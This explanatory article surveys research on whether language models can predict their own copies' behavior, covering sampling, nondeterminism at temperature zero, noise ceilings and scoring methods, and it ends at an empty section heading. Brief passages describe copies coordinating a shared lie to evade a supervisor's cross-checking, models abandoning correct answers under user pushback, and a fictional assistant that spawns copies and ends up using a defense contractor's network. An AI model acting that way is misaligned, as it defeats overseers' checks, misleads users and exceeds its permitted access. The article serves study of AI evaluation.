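# How accurately language models predict the behavior of their own copies

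## What it means for a model to predict its own copy

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The same model holds many separate conversations at once. Self-prediction means predicting in one conversation what the model will do in another. For example, a user can ask a chatbot whether it would refuse a certain request, then make that request in a new conversation and check whether the prediction was right.

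Developers normally learn how a model behaves by running it in tests and recording what it does. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, point out that these tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may encounter, and that long tasks, tasks with tools and tasks with several parties are expensive to construct and hard to measure faithfully. If a model could reliably predict what it would do in these settings, asking it would be far cheaper than testing it.

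AI agents also increasingly work in groups, and some members of a group may run on the same model. Kimi K2.5, for example, can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*). Copies that can predict one another's choices could coordinate without exchanging messages. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) warns that two copies with different prompts could tell the same lie, each by working out what the other would say, so that a supervisor who compared their stories would find no contradiction. Binder and colleagues did not observe this, and the models they trained in self-prediction did not improve on an existing test of coordination.

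Researchers first asked the narrower question of whether a model can tell in advance which questions it will answer correctly. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained models to output, before writing any answer, the probability that they would answer correctly. In 2024, Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, a set of tasks on what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. Later that year, Binder and colleagues directly tested whether models can predict properties of their own answers.

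### Weights, instances and contexts

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, define a model as the function that an architecture and a set of weights together specify. The architecture determines the order of the calculations, and the weights are the numbers used in them, billions in a large model. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one conversation to the next.

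A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To continue a text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. This random draw is called sampling, and it means the same prompt can produce many different answers. A high setting for temperature makes the draw more random, while a setting close to zero makes it nearly fixed.

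An instance is the model taking part in one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin call this a "virtual instance" because instances don't correspond one-to-one with pieces of hardware. A service may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip works on several conversations at once. A copy is another instance running on the same weights as the instance making the prediction. An instance's context is everything it has received before it answers: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, any documents, and any results from tools such as web search.

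Two copies with identical weights can still behave differently, because the probabilities for the next token depend on the whole context. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate channels that carry information from 100 earlier tokens into a single prediction. A different system prompt can therefore change everything that comes after it. Copies with identical contexts can also diverge by chance, since they may sample different tokens at some point and then each continue a different text.

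Arbel and colleagues open with a story, set in 2030, about how copying complicates the idea of a single agent. A household's AI assistant sets out to speed up the internet connection and starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network while others consult an outside service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been piggybacking on a defense contractor's. It is hard for the law to decide whether the assistant and its copies are one agent, since they started out identical, or eighteen, since each has its own task and memory. The question is easier for a forecaster, because eighteen contexts may produce eighteen behaviors, and a record of what one copy did does not settle what the next will do.

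In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. One of his reasons, as Beckmann and Butlin report it, is that a single model behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent description fits all of its behavior. Beckmann and Butlin accept much of this but add that developers train a default character into their models, usually that of a helpful assistant, and that there is evidence that such characters carry over between unrelated conversations. Copies of a model therefore have more in common than their weights. Sharing weights would not help a model predict its copy if the copy's behavior depended entirely on context, whereas a single observation would be enough if context had no effect.

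### When the task is trivial and when it is a test

Any forecast involves a predictor, the instance or model that makes it, and a target, the instance or model whose behavior it concerns. Suppose a researcher shows the predictor a prompt and asks for the exact answer that a copy would give. If the temperature is near zero, the predictor can simply answer the prompt, and its answer will nearly always match the copy's. Binder and colleagues call this the most trivial question of its kind, since a model can get it right by ignoring all the text before the prompt. The predictor hasn't forecast anything in a useful sense, because it has only run the same calculation as the copy.

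Binder and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for a property of the answer. One of their prompts is the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount", which the model has to continue. If a copy would continue with "Fuji", the correct reply to "what would be the second character of your response?" is "u", and the predictor gets no credit for replying "Fuji". It has to arrive at the answer in some form and then work out a further fact about it, without writing out any reasoning.

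The target's behavior has to be measured in a separate context from the forecast, because a forecast in the target's own conversation could change the behavior it predicts. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that having a self-report in the context shifts what a model does next, even when the self-report is a general personality questionnaire that doesn't mention the behavior under study. Binder and colleagues kept the two apart by running the original prompt in a separate context and scoring the forecast against the result.

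A forecast about a copy is a real test when the predictor works from a different context and has to predict a property of the answer, the effect of a change in the prompt, or the rate of a behavior, rather than the answer itself. Binder and colleagues raise an objection to their own experiments: anyone who has the prompt can run the model on it, so a forecast of one short answer has no practical use. Such a forecast is still valuable because it shows whether the ability exists in a setting where results are easy to check, while the practical uses involve behavior that is harder to check.

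### Three targets at increasing distance

The most immediate thing a model can predict about its copy is the copy's answer to a known prompt. Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant, which runs on a language model, "Can I return shoes that I have worn once?" The predictor, running on the same model, has to say whether the assistant's reply will amount to yes or no. Because it has the whole prompt, it could, at least in principle, work out its own answer and check which of the two that answer amounts to. Researchers call this strategy self-simulation.

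Predicting the effect of a changed prompt is harder, because the predictor needs an answer to each version and a comparison between them. For example, it might have to predict whether the reply would differ if the customer added that a clerk had already promised a refund. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) gives an example from school mathematics. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a word problem correctly, with the answer 623. After the researchers inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. Asked separately whether the edit would change their final answer, both models said it would not. This single example was chosen for illustration and gives no error rate, but it shows that a model can solve a problem and still fail to predict what would make it answer wrongly.

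The most distant prediction target is a rate of behavior over many situations, such as how often the assistant will take back a correct answer over a month of conversations because a customer objects. The predictor has no single prompt to simulate and may have only a description of the kind of situation. Blandfort and Pawar measured a very similar rate, recording how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pushback for each subject in a large multiple-choice exam. When asked directly for its own rate, Llama 3.3 70B answered 0% for every subject, although its measured rates varied by subject.

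Blandfort and Pawar suggest why this kind of distance should matter. The calculation that produces a single answer already contains that answer's properties, so training could in principle connect a report to them. A rate across many contexts isn't present in any single calculation, because it depends on how the weights respond in each of those contexts. They offer this as an interpretation that fits their results, and they leave open whether some deeper access to a model's internal states could support reports about rates.

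### Accuracy and self-advantage

Discussions of self-prediction often run two questions together. One is whether the forecast is accurate, which a researcher settles by comparing it with the target's measured behavior. The other is whether it is more accurate than a forecast of the same target by a different model, known as a cross-prediction. The difference between the two scores is the self-advantage:

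self-advantage = accuracy of self-prediction − accuracy of cross-prediction

A model can predict its own behavior well without predicting it better than another model can. Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict whether hints or follow-up questions would change its answers, for instance whether it would switch when a user asked "Are you sure?". It was right 74.5% of the time. Always guessing its most common behavior would have scored 50%, so its predictions distinguished between cases to some extent. They then trained GPT-4o on examples of Llama's behavior to make the same predictions about Llama, and it was right 76.5% of the time, which gives Llama a self-advantage of minus two percentage points.

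A model can also predict its own answers poorly but still better than another model does. On a different set of tasks in the same work, Llama predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time.

Kadavath and colleagues had identified this problem two years earlier. A model that forecasts which questions it will get right may have learned only how hard questions are for most models, and nothing about its own knowledge. They took two models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training text, and trained each to forecast which trivia questions A could answer and, separately, which B could. They scored the forecasts on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect separation of questions the target could answer from those it couldn't. With A as the target, A scored 0.8633 and B scored 0.8631, so both forecast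 well and A had almost no advantage in predicting itself. With B as the target, B scored 0.8717 and A scored 0.8460. Averaging over both directions, which cancels out differences in the models' general forecasting skill, gives a self-prediction advantage of about 0.013. Most of what the models had learned evidently applied to both.

A developer who only wants to know what a model will do needs an accurate forecast from any source. Self-advantage, meaning a model's edge over other forecasters in predicting itself, matters to someone deciding whether to ask the model itself. It also bears on whether the model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that it can use but an outside observer with the same records cannot. Zeng and colleagues deliberately measure only accuracy. They note that a correct self-report might come from internal access, cues in the prompt or general knowledge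 of how language models behave, and their scoring does not distinguish among these. When they compared forecasters, a stronger Qwen model could predict Llama's behavior better than Llama could, although another pair of models showed some self-advantage on the same task.

A model can describe itself correctly without inspecting itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that says it is a transformer, the standard architecture, because its training taught it to. Lindsey's stricter requirement is that the report must change when the internal state it describes changes. He tests this by adding the pattern for a known concept to the model's internal activity and asking whether the model notices anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, detecting and naming the added concept about 20% of the time under the most favorable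 settings.

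## Measuring what the copy does and how far copies agree

To score a forecast, a researcher needs a record of what the copy did. A single answer may not be enough, because a second copy given the same prompt might answer differently. Disagreement between copies also limits how well anyone, including the model itself, can predict what a copy will do.

### Running the target

After running the target in its own context, the researcher extracts the property being measured from the answer. A short program can identify the second character of a reply, but deciding whether a shop's assistant gave in to a customer requires a judge, often another language model with fixed instructions. Blandfort and Pawar used a fixed grader wherever their tests needed one. When a test asked the target to compare two options, they also ran it with the options in reverse order, so that a habit of picking the first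 one would not be mistaken for a preference.

Some answers lack the property being predicted. For example, the target may refuse, or write a paragraph when the prompt asked for a number. Binder and colleagues excluded these prompts because no forecast about them could be correct, so their accuracy figures cover only prompts that the target answered in the expected form.

For those figures, they ran the target at temperature zero. To find out how its answers varied, they drew 20 answers per prompt at temperature 1, the setting that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The share of the 20 answers with a given property is a fairly rough estimate of that property's probability. If the true probability is 0.6, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 0.11.

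### The best possible score on a single answer

Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked to name an animal, says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. Someone who knows these probabilities exactly and has to name one answer should always say "cat", and will be right 60% of the time. Nobody can do better without knowing how the random draw will fall. In general, if *p*ᵢ is the probability that the target gives answer *i*, then

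probability that the best single guess is right = max *p*ᵢ

This is the noise ceiling for a single answer, the best score that a perfect predictor could get given the randomness in the target.

A copy might instead predict by drawing an answer of its own from the same probabilities. It is right whenever the two draws match. Both are "cat" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, both are "bear" with probability 0.09, and both are "bat" with probability 0.01, which makes 0.46 in total:

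probability that a sampled guess is right = Σ *p*ᵢ²

The same sum is the rate at which two copies agree on the prompt. It cannot exceed max *p*ᵢ because it is an average of the probabilities *p*ᵢ, weighted by how often each answer occurs.

The gap between 0.60 and 0.46 matters for any comparison of self-prediction with cross-prediction. A predictor that reproduced the target's calculation perfectly and then sampled from the result would score 0.46, while a different model that had been given a long record of the target's answers could predict "cat" every time and score 0.60. An experimenter who overlooked this might conclude that the target had less information about its own behavior than the other model had. Running the predictor at a temperature near zero avoids most of the problem, because it then gives its most probable answer.

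The ceiling also depends on how the researcher records the target's behavior. On the animal question, a perfect predictor is right 60% of the time if the target runs once per prompt, but always right if the target runs many times and the researcher scores forecasts against its most frequent answer. A reported accuracy therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how many times the target ran.

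Coarser properties of an answer, such as its second letter, are easier to predict because they merge different answers. Suppose a model answers "cat" with probability 0.6, "bear" with probability 0.3 and "bat" with probability 0.1. The second letter is then "a" with probability 0.7 and "e" with probability 0.3. Predicting the second letter instead of the whole word raises the accuracy of the best guess from 60% to 70%, and that of a guess sampled from the same distribution from 46% to 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. In general, merging two answers with probabilities *p* and *q* replaces *p*² + *q*² with (*p* + *q*)², which is larger by 2*pq*, or 2 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.12 in this example.

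Merging answers into a coarser property doesn't always make the best guess more accurate. If the question is about the first letter, "bear" and "bat" merge into "b" with probability 0.4, and "c" keeps its 0.6. The best guess is still right 60% of the time, although the agreement rate between copies rises to 0.52. Merging never lowers either number. The best possible accuracy on a yes-or-no property is at least 50% however random the target is, so a higher score on a coarser property doesn't by itself mean better prediction.

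### What temperature does to agreement

A language model first computes a score for each token, and the software then converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. The temperature *T* divides every score before this conversion. For an answer that is one token long, the effect is to raise each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescale so that the results add up to 1:

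*p*ᵢ at temperature *T* = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

The probabilities on the right are for temperature 1. Suppose each animal name is a single token. At *T* = 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.46, gives "cat" a probability of about 0.78. At *T* = 2 the power is one half, so the probabilities become their square roots, 0.77, 0.55 and 0.32. Dividing by their sum gives "cat" a probability of about 0.47.

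| Temperature | Animal: best guess | Animal: sampled guess | Second letter: best guess | Second letter: sampled guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

The figures for the second letter are the sums of the adjusted probabilities of "cat" and "bat". Applying the formula directly to the letter probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would give the wrong result, 0.84 instead of 0.80 at *T* = 0.5, because temperature changes token probabilities directly and a property's probabilities only through them.

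As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "cat" approaches 1, and so does the ceiling. A researcher can therefore make a target more predictable by lowering its temperature. The result then holds for copies at that temperature, but an assistant that customers use may well run at a higher one.

### Why long answers diverge

The software applies the temperature formula separately at every token, given the tokens already drawn, so the formula doesn't hold for a long answer as a whole. Suppose a reply starts with "Yes" 40% of the time and then always ends there. The other 60% of the time it starts with "The" and continues in one of ten equally likely ways. "Yes" is the most probable complete reply, at 0.40 against 0.06 for each of the others. But "The" is the more probable first token, so lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the probability of "Yes" to 0.31, and near temperature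 zero the model would almost never give that reply. If the formula held for complete replies, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would instead raise the probability of "Yes" to 0.82.

Length also makes exact agreement rare, even when each step is nearly certain. Suppose that at every token the model gives the most likely token a probability of 0.99 and gives one alternative the rest. Two copies then sample the same token with probability 0.99² + 0.01², or about 0.98. If the steps are independent, they produce the same 100 tokens with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. A predictor that always chooses the most likely token gets all 100 tokens right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, which is still only about 0.37.

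Real steps are not independent. The model has almost no choice about some tokens, such as the second half of a name, but several good options for others. Once two copies have diverged, the first difference leads to later ones. The calculation is best read as an estimate of how soon copies first diverge. It doesn't measure how likely they are to disagree about a property, because two differently worded replies can both grant the refund.

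### Why copies can differ at temperature zero

Two copies given the same context often write different text even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding). In theory their outputs should be identical, which would leave no randomness in what the forecaster has to predict.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that copies of a model can respond differently to the same prompt even at temperature zero. The company gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. From the next token, 992 copies continued with "Queens, New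 York" and eight with "New York City".

By the formulas above, a predictor that always named the most common full text would be right 7.8% of the time, and two copies would match each other no more often than that. The best guess about which of the two phrases comes next would be right 99.2% of the time, and all 1,000 texts place Feynman's birth in New York. Copies that rarely write the same text can therefore still be almost perfectly predictable in some property of it.

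The cause is that computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model adds many numbers for every token, and differences in the order of addition cause tiny differences in the final scores.

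Earlier in 2025, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had traced the differences to rounding and attributed the changing order of additions to the many threads that a graphics processor (GPU) runs in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab found that explanation incomplete. When it repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. But the order does change with the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, because the software splits up its sums differently for different sizes. Busier servers form larger batches, so a copy's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which neither the user nor the predictor can know.

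Later experiments support this account. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each text through a small Qwen model twice by itself and once in a batch of 32. The two solo runs always matched. Batching changed the top-ranked token at 62 of 32,640 steps, and all 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading tokens had nearly equal scores. In a near-tie reported by Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another, so the two runs produced different words.

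Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured how often tokens changed with the batch in five open models on mathematics and programming problems. They counted only positions up to the first difference, because after it the two runs are continuing different texts. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens changed, and the rate for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of mathematics problems was 0.48%. If changes at that rate were independent, two copies would write the same 100 tokens about 62% of the time and the same 500 tokens about 9% of the time.

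Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through the same model twice, first one at a time and then on a server under load, with answers of 512 tokens. The two answers typically matched for the first few hundred tokens, and some matched to the end. Most pairs diverged almost immediately after the first difference.

Some methods of speeding up generation can also change the output. In speculative decoding, a process that uses less compute drafts several tokens, and the full model checks them together. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), greedy output checked four tokens at a time differed from the reference text on 90 of 150 prompts.

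Whether these differences between copies affect the property being forecast depends on the task. In the Feynman texts, the birthplace barely changed. Yuan and colleagues found a much larger effect on hard mathematics problems. They ran models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. For a DeepSeek model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, accuracy on a set of competition problems varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and answer length varied by about 9,000 tokens. For two models that don't reason at length, the standard deviation in accuracy was below 2 points. Long reasoning contains more near-ties at which two copies can diverge, and a different line of reasoning can lead to a different answer. Even at temperature zero, then, whether a copy will solve a given problem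 may not be fixed.

### Making copies agree

Copies agree more when numbers are stored with more digits. Over the same 32,640 steps, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 changed tokens with bfloat16 (a common 16-bit format), 45 with another 16-bit format that keeps more digits, and none with a 32-bit format. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that accuracy hardly varied between set-ups in 32-bit arithmetic, although it takes more memory and time.

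Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the summing routines so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 Feynman texts then came out identical, but a test job that took 26 seconds with the usual routines took 42 seconds with the improved version of the new ones. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, built the method in and cut the average slowdown to about 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The slowdown can still be large on a shared server. Gond and colleagues found that when one request out of eleven needed reproducible output, the whole batch had to use the slower routines and total output fell by 56%.

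Fixing the order of addition doesn't remove the randomness of sampling above temperature zero. To remove that, the server also has to fix the seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) stresses that each remedy addresses only one of the two causes of variation. SGLang lets users set a seed for each request. If the order of addition is also fixed, two copies with the same context and seed give the same answer at any temperature.

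Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained small models to favor one token more clearly at each step. The share of answers that differed between solo and batched runs fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. This remedy is less suitable for measuring self-prediction because it changes the model whose copies the researcher set out to study.

They also show why checking agreement once is not enough. With inputs of 512 tokens, their model gave identical results at every batch size they tried. With 384 tokens, results were identical in batches of 32, but in batches of 8 or 16 more than half of the steps showed small numerical differences. A researcher who tested only 512-token inputs would conclude that copies always agree. It is safer to repeat the target's runs under the same conditions as the experiment and report how often they match.

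With reproducible serving, the target always gives the same output for the same prompt, which raises the noise ceiling to 100%. This doesn't improve the forecast, because the predictor's prompt also contains the question about its copy, and a different prompt can change the answer much more than rounding errors do.

### The noise ceiling for rates

When the forecast is of a rate, such as how often an assistant abandons a correct answer under pressure, the measured rate varies by chance. If the true rate is *q* and the researcher runs the target *n* times, the measured rate has a standard error of √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). With ten runs and a true rate of 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/10), or about 0.16, so a copy that gives in half the time will quite often do so in three or seven of the ten runs.

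Researchers usually want to know whether a model can tell the situations where a behavior is common from those where it is rare. They measure the rate in each situation and compute the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly in line and 0 when they are unrelated. A perfect predictor would know every true rate, but the measured rates also contain sampling error. Its correlation with them is

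ceiling = SD of true rates / √(SD of true rates² + standard error²)

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rates differ between situations. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.15 and each measurement has the error just calculated, the ceiling is 0.15 / √(0.0225 + 0.025), or about 0.69. This slightly overstates the noise, since the error is largest at a rate of 0.5 and smaller elsewhere. Allowing for that, with rates centered on 0.5, gives about 0.71.

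A second measurement of the same rates, with ten new runs in each situation, would correlate with the first at only about 0.47, the square of 0.69. Two noisy measurements correlate less with each other than either does with the true rates, just as two sampled animals match less often than the best guess is right.

More runs raise this ceiling, but they don't make a single random answer easier to predict. With 40 runs per situation, the ceiling in the example is about 0.88, and with 100 it is about 0.95. The ceiling depends just as much on how widely the true rates vary between situations. If their standard deviation is only 0.05, ten runs per situation give a ceiling of about 0.30, so a forecast that correlated at 0.25 would be close to the best possible. Long tasks with tools are expensive to run, so their measured rates are likely to come from few runs and have low ceilings.

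Blandfort and Pawar estimated a ceiling for each combination of model and test with a parametric bootstrap, which simulates the measurement many times to see how much noise it introduces. They report each correlation both as measured and divided by its ceiling. In the example above, a forecast that correlates at 0.35 reaches about half the correlation a perfect predictor could. This ratio is unreliable when the ceiling is close to zero, so they dropped combinations in which the behavior was too noisy or hardly varied. They chose which ones to drop using only the measured behavior, not the forecasts, so the choice could not favor one prediction method over another.

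## Asking for the prediction and scoring it

After recording the target's behavior, the researcher asks another instance to predict it. The same model can appear accurate or inaccurate depending on how the researcher words the question, treats refusals and computes the score.

### The form of the question

The most direct question is "What would you output if you received this prompt?" A model can get it right by ignoring the hypothetical and answering the prompt, but this shortcut fails if the surrounding conversation matters. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) gives the example of a user called Annie who asks a model how it would respond to "Hi, my name is Eliza". If the model misses the hypothetical, it might ask Annie whether she wants to change her name. Even if it understands and greets Eliza, it may predict the wrong wording. Scoring these predictions is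 awkward because two copies rarely write exactly the same text.

Asking a model for a property of its output, rather than the output itself, prevents it from succeeding by just answering the original prompt. Binder and colleagues gave models a sequence of numbers and asked whether their continuation would be odd or even. They also described a chance to raise prices sharply, with lettered options for going ahead or calling it unfair to customers, and asked whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking option. A model that ignores the hypothetical wrongly replies with a number in the first case and a letter in the second. The property must also depend on the model. Any capable model can work out that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6, so a correct answer to that question isn't evidence of self-prediction. Binder and colleagues therefore chose prompts that different models tend to answer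 differently.

A yes-or-no question about a change, like the "Are you sure?" test described earlier, involves the copy's behavior both before and after the change. Zeng and colleagues built much of their benchmark around edits to the prompt. A yes-or-no answer can't show that the copy is almost equally likely to go either way, so researchers sometimes ask for a probability instead and compare it with the rate over repeated runs.

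The predictor can also compare situations. Ezra and colleagues asked models to sort four exam questions from easiest to hardest for themselves. A question counted as easier if the model answered it correctly, and when two answers were equally correct, the question with the shorter answer counted as easier. The score is the share of the six possible pairs that the model put in the right order. If the true order is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model predicts 1, 4, 2, 3, it has four pairs right and scores 0.67. Ranking suits a model that overestimates the difficulty of every question but still orders them correctly. It doesn't show whether the model predicts that it will fail one question or all four.

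### Whether the predictor may reason in writing

Binder and colleagues don't let the model reason in writing, so it has to work out the property internally. If it could write first, it might write out its answer to the prompt and then read off the second character, which would mostly test whether it can follow a two-step procedure. A researcher who only wants the most accurate forecast has no reason to forbid written reasoning.

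Having a model write out predictions of its own answers has helped little in practice. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes a test in which a model proposes the smallest edit to an input that would change its own answer. DeepSeek-R1 70B, a reasoning model, succeeded on 21.44% of house-price examples. When told to consider candidate edits and predict its answer to each in writing, it succeeded on 23.34%, but its written predictions were often wrong and its edits were further from the smallest possible.

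Zeng and colleagues illustrate failure with a case that suggests one way this happens. Claude Opus 4.7 had to estimate how likely its solution to a programming problem was to call any of a list of built-in functions. It reasoned that one of them, `max()`, was the usual choice for such a problem and gave a probability of 0.92. Only one of five sampled solutions called a listed function. Five is a small sample, but if the true probability were 0.92, a result that low would occur in about one of every 5,000 sets of five. The model had reasoned about what code for this problem usually looks like, but most of its own solutions were different.

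The target can also reason in writing while the predictor may not. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, had models reason through ethical dilemmas with two options, ten times each, and recorded the probability of each choice. They then asked the same models, without written reasoning, to predict what they would choose. As a control, the models also answered the dilemmas directly without reasoning. The measure of error was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the true probabilities *p*ᵢ with the forecast probabilities *q*ᵢ:

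divergence = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer to its reasoned choices than its direct answers were. Naphade and colleagues take this as proof that the model has access to its later decision, but a forecast can also score better simply by being less confident, because the measure penalizes confident errors heavily. Suppose a copy picks the first option 70% of the time after reasoning. A direct answer that gives that option 99% has a divergence of 0.78, while an uninformative forecast of 50% has a divergence of 0.08. Direct answers are therefore a weak control unless the researcher also reports the score of a constant 50% forecast.

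### Refusals and malformed answers

In Binder and colleagues' experiments, models that hadn't been trained in self-prediction refused about half of the hypothetical questions, sometimes explaining that a language model can't predict what it would have said. Other replies had the wrong form, such as a whole word in place of a single character. The researchers counted both kinds of reply as wrong so that a model couldn't improve its score by choosing which questions to decline, though they hadn't seen any model do this.

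Counting refusals as wrong greatly lowers the scores of untrained models. GPT-4o was right on 32.6% of questions before training. If it refused half of them, as untrained models did overall, it was right on about 65% of those it answered. The 32.6% therefore reflects willingness to answer as well as ability to predict. The rule also puts the model at a disadvantage against a baseline that always gives the most common answer, because the baseline never refuses. Excluding refusals could instead inflate a model's score, since it might answer only the easy questions. Reporting the share of questions answered, along with accuracy on those questions and on all questions, is more informative.

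Ezra and colleagues likewise counted badly formatted forecasts as wrong, but for the sorting task they also gave the accuracy on valid rankings alone. In another of their tests, models predicted whether they would answer or refuse about 1,000 requests, some of them dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 32% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A score that low could come from badly formatted forecasts or from consistently predicting the opposite of what the model did. Nearly all the models wrongly predicted a refusal more often than they wrongly predicted an answer.

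### Raw accuracy and skill

A high accuracy may only mean that the target rarely varies. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a prompt edit changes a model's answer on 5% of prompts. A predictor that always replies "no flip" then scores 0.95 without distinguishing any prompt from any other. If the answers flipped on half of the prompts, the same reply would score 0.50. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule:

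skill = score − baseline score

For questions with a fixed set of answers, skill is the predictor's accuracy minus the accuracy of always giving the target's most common answer. A predictor that always predicts "no flip" therefore has a skill of 0, whether the target flips rarely or on half of its prompts. A model that is right 70% of the time about a target that flips on half of its prompts has a skill of 0.20, although always predicting "no flip" for a target that rarely flips can give a higher raw score.

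The baseline uses a record of the target's behavior that the predictor has no access to, so an untrained model can have some information about individual prompts and still score below it.

The choice of baseline can also change how good a result looks. In a word-association test, Ezra and colleagues asked models which of several words they would list as associations for a given word. The best model, o4-mini, scored 63%, which they compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. But most of the words did not appear in the models' lists, so always answering "no" would have scored above 50%. Against that baseline, o4-mini's 13-point margin may shrink or disappear.

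The same skill can be a large or small share of the possible gain, depending on the baseline. If the noise ceiling is 1, a score of 0.97 against a baseline of 0.95 gives a skill of 0.02, which is 40% of the possible gain. With a baseline of 0.50, the same skill is only 4% of the possible gain. Dividing skill by the gap between the baseline and the noise ceiling corrects for this.

A model can also have negative skill and still make useful forecasts of rare events. Suppose 5 of 100 prompts flip the answer, and a model predicts nine flips, including four of the five real ones. It is right on 94 prompts, one fewer than if it had always predicted no flip, so its skill is −0.01. Yet a developer who checked the nine flagged prompts would find four of the five flips. For rare behavior, it helps to also report recall, the share of real cases that the model predicted (here 80%), and precision, the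 share of predicted cases that were real (here 44%).

### Scoring a predicted rate

For predicted rates, researchers can add two measures to the correlation described earlier. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between predicted and measured rates, ignoring its direction. The signed bias is the average of predicted minus measured, so it is positive when the model overestimates. Suppose the measured rates in four situations are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%:

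| Predicted rates (%) | Correlation | Mean absolute error (points) | Signed bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 70, 80 | 1 | 40 | +40 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | undefined | 25 | −25 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | undefined | 10 | 0 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | −1 | 20 | 0 |

The first forecast has a perfect correlation score although every number in it is 40 points too high. The constant 25% forecast has the lowest mean absolute error, but it doesn't help anyone find the worst situation. Signed bias shows when a model predicts better behavior than it actually produces, but it is zero for the reversed forecast because the errors cancel out. Correlation is undefined for any constant forecast because the calculation divides by the forecast's standard deviation, which is zero, as Blandfort and Pawar found with Llama 3.3 70B's constant forecast of 0%. They also compared forecasts about "you" with answers to a generic-agent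 question, which asks about capable AI agents in general.

Zeng and colleagues score a single predicted rate as one minus the squared error, so the forecast of 0.92 for a measured rate of 0.20 gets 1 − 0.72², or about 0.48. This scale is generous, because a model that always answered 0.5 would never score below 0.75. These scores therefore also need a baseline, in this case the target's average rate.

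Binder and colleagues checked predicted probabilities with a form of absolute error. They sampled answers and forecasts repeatedly, grouped properties that were about equally probable, and compared the average probability in each group with the average forecast. For the second letter of an animal name, forecasts by Llama 3.1 70B, before it was trained to predict itself, were off by 23 percentage points on average. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group, so individual forecasts may have been further off.

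### What untrained models achieve on single prompts

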